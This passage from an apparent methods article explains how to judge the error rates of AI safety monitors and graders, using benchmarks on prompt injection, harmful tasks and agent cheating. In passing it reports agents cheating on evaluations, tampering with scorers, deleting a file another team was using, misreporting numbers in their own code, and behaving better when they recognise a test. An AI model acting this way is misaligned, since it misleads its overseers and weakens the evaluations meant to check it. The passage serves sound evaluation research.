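This amounts to using the Rogan–Gladen formula twice. The numerator estimates how many flagged runs are really unsafe, and the denominator estimates how many runs are unsafe overall. Both estimates should also be divided by the labels' J, but this cancels, so correcting the detector's sensitivity requires only the labels' specificity. Likewise, correcting its specificity requires only the labels' sensitivity. For the perfect detector, the corrected sensitivity is (200 − 4) ÷ (396 − 200), or 100%.

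The correction can give plausible results when about a quarter of patients have a condition. One study compared a cell test for precancerous lesions with biopsy, which has an estimated sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 91%. The correction raised the cell test's sensitivity from 65% to 89% and its specificity from 89% to 96%.

The correction becomes unstable when the condition is rare, because the denominator is then a small difference between two larger numbers. In the example, the perfect detector's corrected sensitivity would be 67% if developers assumed that the labels had a specificity of 0.99 instead of 0.98, and 202% if they assumed 0.97. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found impossible values in real data on tooth decay. Dentists had found deep decay in 21 of 407 teeth, and the corrected sensitivities of two detection devices were 104% and 109%. In simulations where 1% or 2% of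 patients had the disease, the corrected sensitivity averaged over four trillion. They advise using other methods when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of cases have the condition, which rules out the correction for most safety monitoring of ordinary runs.

Shared errors cause a subtler problem. Suppose a detector flags 160 of the 200 unsafe runs, along with 20 of the 196 safe runs that the labellers wrongly marked as unsafe. Its true sensitivity is 80%, but the correction gives a plausible 90%. If it flagged half of the mislabelled runs, the correction would give 129%. As with corrected success rates, an impossible value can also arise by chance, so it doesn't prove that errors are shared.

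### High agreement by default

Many studies report only how often a detector's output matches its reference. If 1% of runs are unsafe, a detector that never flags anything matches correct labels 99% of the time.

In a real example from *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026), agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values, and an automatic detector flagged runs in which the agent had checked a result. The detector agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs (83%). But the reviewer had found checking in only six runs, so a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed on 75 (93%). The actual detector found four of the six and raised 12 false alarms, mostly because it counted any repeated calculation as a check. Its precision was therefore 25%, and its kappa with the reviewer was only 0.29. Two other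 annotators, who hadn't seen any labels, had a kappa with each other no higher than that.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan et al., 2026) validated its evaluator more thoroughly than most, but also reported only agreement and kappa for it. Each of the benchmark's 128 tasks pairs an ordinary request with a document containing a hidden malicious instruction. GPT-5.4 judges every run on four questions.

| Question | Reference | Runs | Agreement | Kappa |
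|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the user's task? | programmed checks | 360 | 92.5% | 0.83 |
| Did the attack succeed? | programmed checks | 360 | 89.7% | 0.77 |
| Did the attack leave a lasting change? | human labels | 300 | 84.3% | 0.65 |
| Did the agent point out the risk? | human labels | 300 | 85.7% | 0.69 |

Attacks succeed often on this benchmark, in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs depending on the model and the software that connects it to its tools, so agreement is more informative than it would be for rare events. But it doesn't show whether the roughly 37 disagreements about attack success were false alarms or misses. If the judge raised false alarms on 13% of safe runs, an agent that resisted every attack would score about 13%, the same as GLM-5.2's best result. That rate would account for around 25 of the 37 disagreements, so the published agreement doesn't rule it out.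 Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the validation doesn't make the judge error-free. Publishing the four cells of each comparison would show how many disagreements were false alarms and how many were misses.

F1, another common summary, combines precision and sensitivity into one number and gives no direct credit for recognizing safe runs. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined its use in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to decide whether recorded agent runs are unsafe. Of its 571 records, 52.7% are. Always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of

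2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69,

which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although all five can tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives this strategy 0.5, the same as guessing.

F1 also changes with how common unsafe runs are. The grader from the start of this section would have an F1 of 0.93 on R-Judge's mix of records, but only 0.26 if 1% of runs were unsafe. A good score on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a detector will raise in ordinary use.

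### What counts as unsafe

Some apparent grading errors come from an unclear definition of "unsafe". A monitor that treats every departure from an approved path as unsafe will flag harmless ones, such as an extra look-up. If 3% of safe runs depart from the path and 1% of all runs are unsafe, about three in four alarms will be false even if the monitor makes no other mistakes.

It isn't always obvious which departures are harmless. In the study by Adeniji and colleagues, agents often received a wrong value from the calculator and continued with the right one, without recalculating or mentioning the problem. These quiet corrections made up 10% of the wrong results that could be traced for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 85% for Mistral Large 3. (The shares are approximate because the flag for quiet corrections found only 50–71% of the cases that annotators identified, and 75–87% of the cases it flagged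 were correct.) A monitor that required a visible check would penalize Mistral far more, although its answers were often correct. That seems unfair for arithmetic, but an agent that silently replaced readings from a laboratory instrument or figures from a financial record could be dangerous.

Conversely, an agent can take an unsafe step and still reach a correct outcome. In one HarnessRisk task, the agent has to set up a document search and summarize three policies, but the accompanying file includes instructions to store a password-like token in plain text and share the files more widely. An agent can follow those instructions and still deliver a perfect summary. Depending on the connecting software, 38% to 59% of all runs completed the user's task but were unsafe.

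A failed attempt to cause harm is harder to classify. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. This is correct only if the target condition is harm done rather than willingness to do harm. When the target is harm done, agents can look safer because they are less capable.

Wang and colleagues ran 18 models on R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The three benchmarks ranked the models differently. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1, but the second-worst InjecAgent score, and it recognized only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. This disagreement means that no single one of these scores can stand for an agent's safety in general. It doesn't show that any of the benchmarks is wrong, because they measure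 different things.

InjecAgent also leaves invalid outputs out of its scores. In the lowest case, only 38.7% of a model's runs produced valid outputs. Counting the other 61.3% as safe rather than unsafe would raise that model's share of safe runs by 61 points.

Even with an agreed definition, careful people disagree about individual runs. Both annotators flagged eight of the 80 ordering conversations as defective, and only one annotator flagged another eight. The defect rate is 10% if both must flag a conversation and 20% if one is enough. Publishing both rates is more informative than publishing a single rate agreed on after discussion.

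### What a cheating rate of 0.8% can show

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, compared with 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one example, which some people would call careless rather than cheating, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using.

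The tracker's overview gives these rates without the error rates of the method that detects cheating. Even so, 0.8% does show that the method rarely raises false alarms on Astra's runs, since more frequent false alarms would have produced a higher figure. The true cheating rate could be zero, if every alarm was false. At the other extreme, if every alarm was real, it is 0.8% divided by the sensitivity:

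| Sensitivity for Astra's cheating | Highest true rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 8% |

These figures ignore sampling error, which matters when a rate rests on a handful of alarms.

The detector flagged 62.8% of the runs by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A detector that does better than chance can't flag a larger share of runs than its sensitivity, so this one must catch at least about 63% of that model's cheating. If it does equally well on Astra, Astra's true cheating rate is at most about 1.3%.

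But a more capable agent may cheat in ways that are harder to spot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a new benchmark for cheating. After skimming the runs that the grader had flagged, peralice thought the flags were bugs in the grader. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, so the flags were correct. A hurried reviewer would have removed them and published a cheating rate that was too low.

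Large differences between agents are safer to interpret than the rates themselves. If false alarms are negligible, Astra and Neon could have the same true cheating rate only if the detector were ten times as sensitive to Neon's cheating as to Astra's. The gap between Astra and Sol is much less certain, because a false-alarm rate of 0.3% on Sol's runs and none on Astra's would explain it.

Audits of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, show how widely cheating rates can vary. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of its logs, and that another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis individually audited 1,518 runs by 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of passes when the models were not instructed against it.

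The 37.1% and NIST's 0.3% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of passes and the second is a share of logs. In the new study, 41.5% of attempts passed but only 26.1% passed without cheating, so 15.4% of all attempts passed by cheating. That is still about 50 times NIST's figure. If missed cases explained the whole difference, NIST's tool would have caught only about 2% of the cheating, which seems unlikely. The models were different, and the conditions may have been too.

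The cheating rate NIST reports is best read as a confirmed minimum. People checked every reported case of successful cheating, but NIST warns that its tool may have missed others and that the figures are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". NIST also recommends that evaluators who can't publish transcripts at least explain how they looked for cheating.

Even a perfectly measured rate applies only to the tasks and conditions of the test. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a report from the AI safety research institute MIRI, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one early set of tasks. In one of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% after a line was added identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. peralice calls these results tentative,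 but they suggest that an agent may behave better when it recognizes a test than in ordinary use.

Evaluators could make a low rate much more informative by reading some of the unflagged runs. Suppose the detector flags eight of 1,000 runs and experts confirm all eight. The experts then read a random 300 of the other 992 and find no cheating. If they never miss cheating, the 3 ÷ (n·s) rule implies that at most about 1% of the unflagged runs involve it, so the total rate is at most about 1.8%. If they catch only half of the cheating, the limit is about 2.8%. At 11 minutes per run, the pace of the τ²-bench annotators, reading the 300 runs would take 55 hours.
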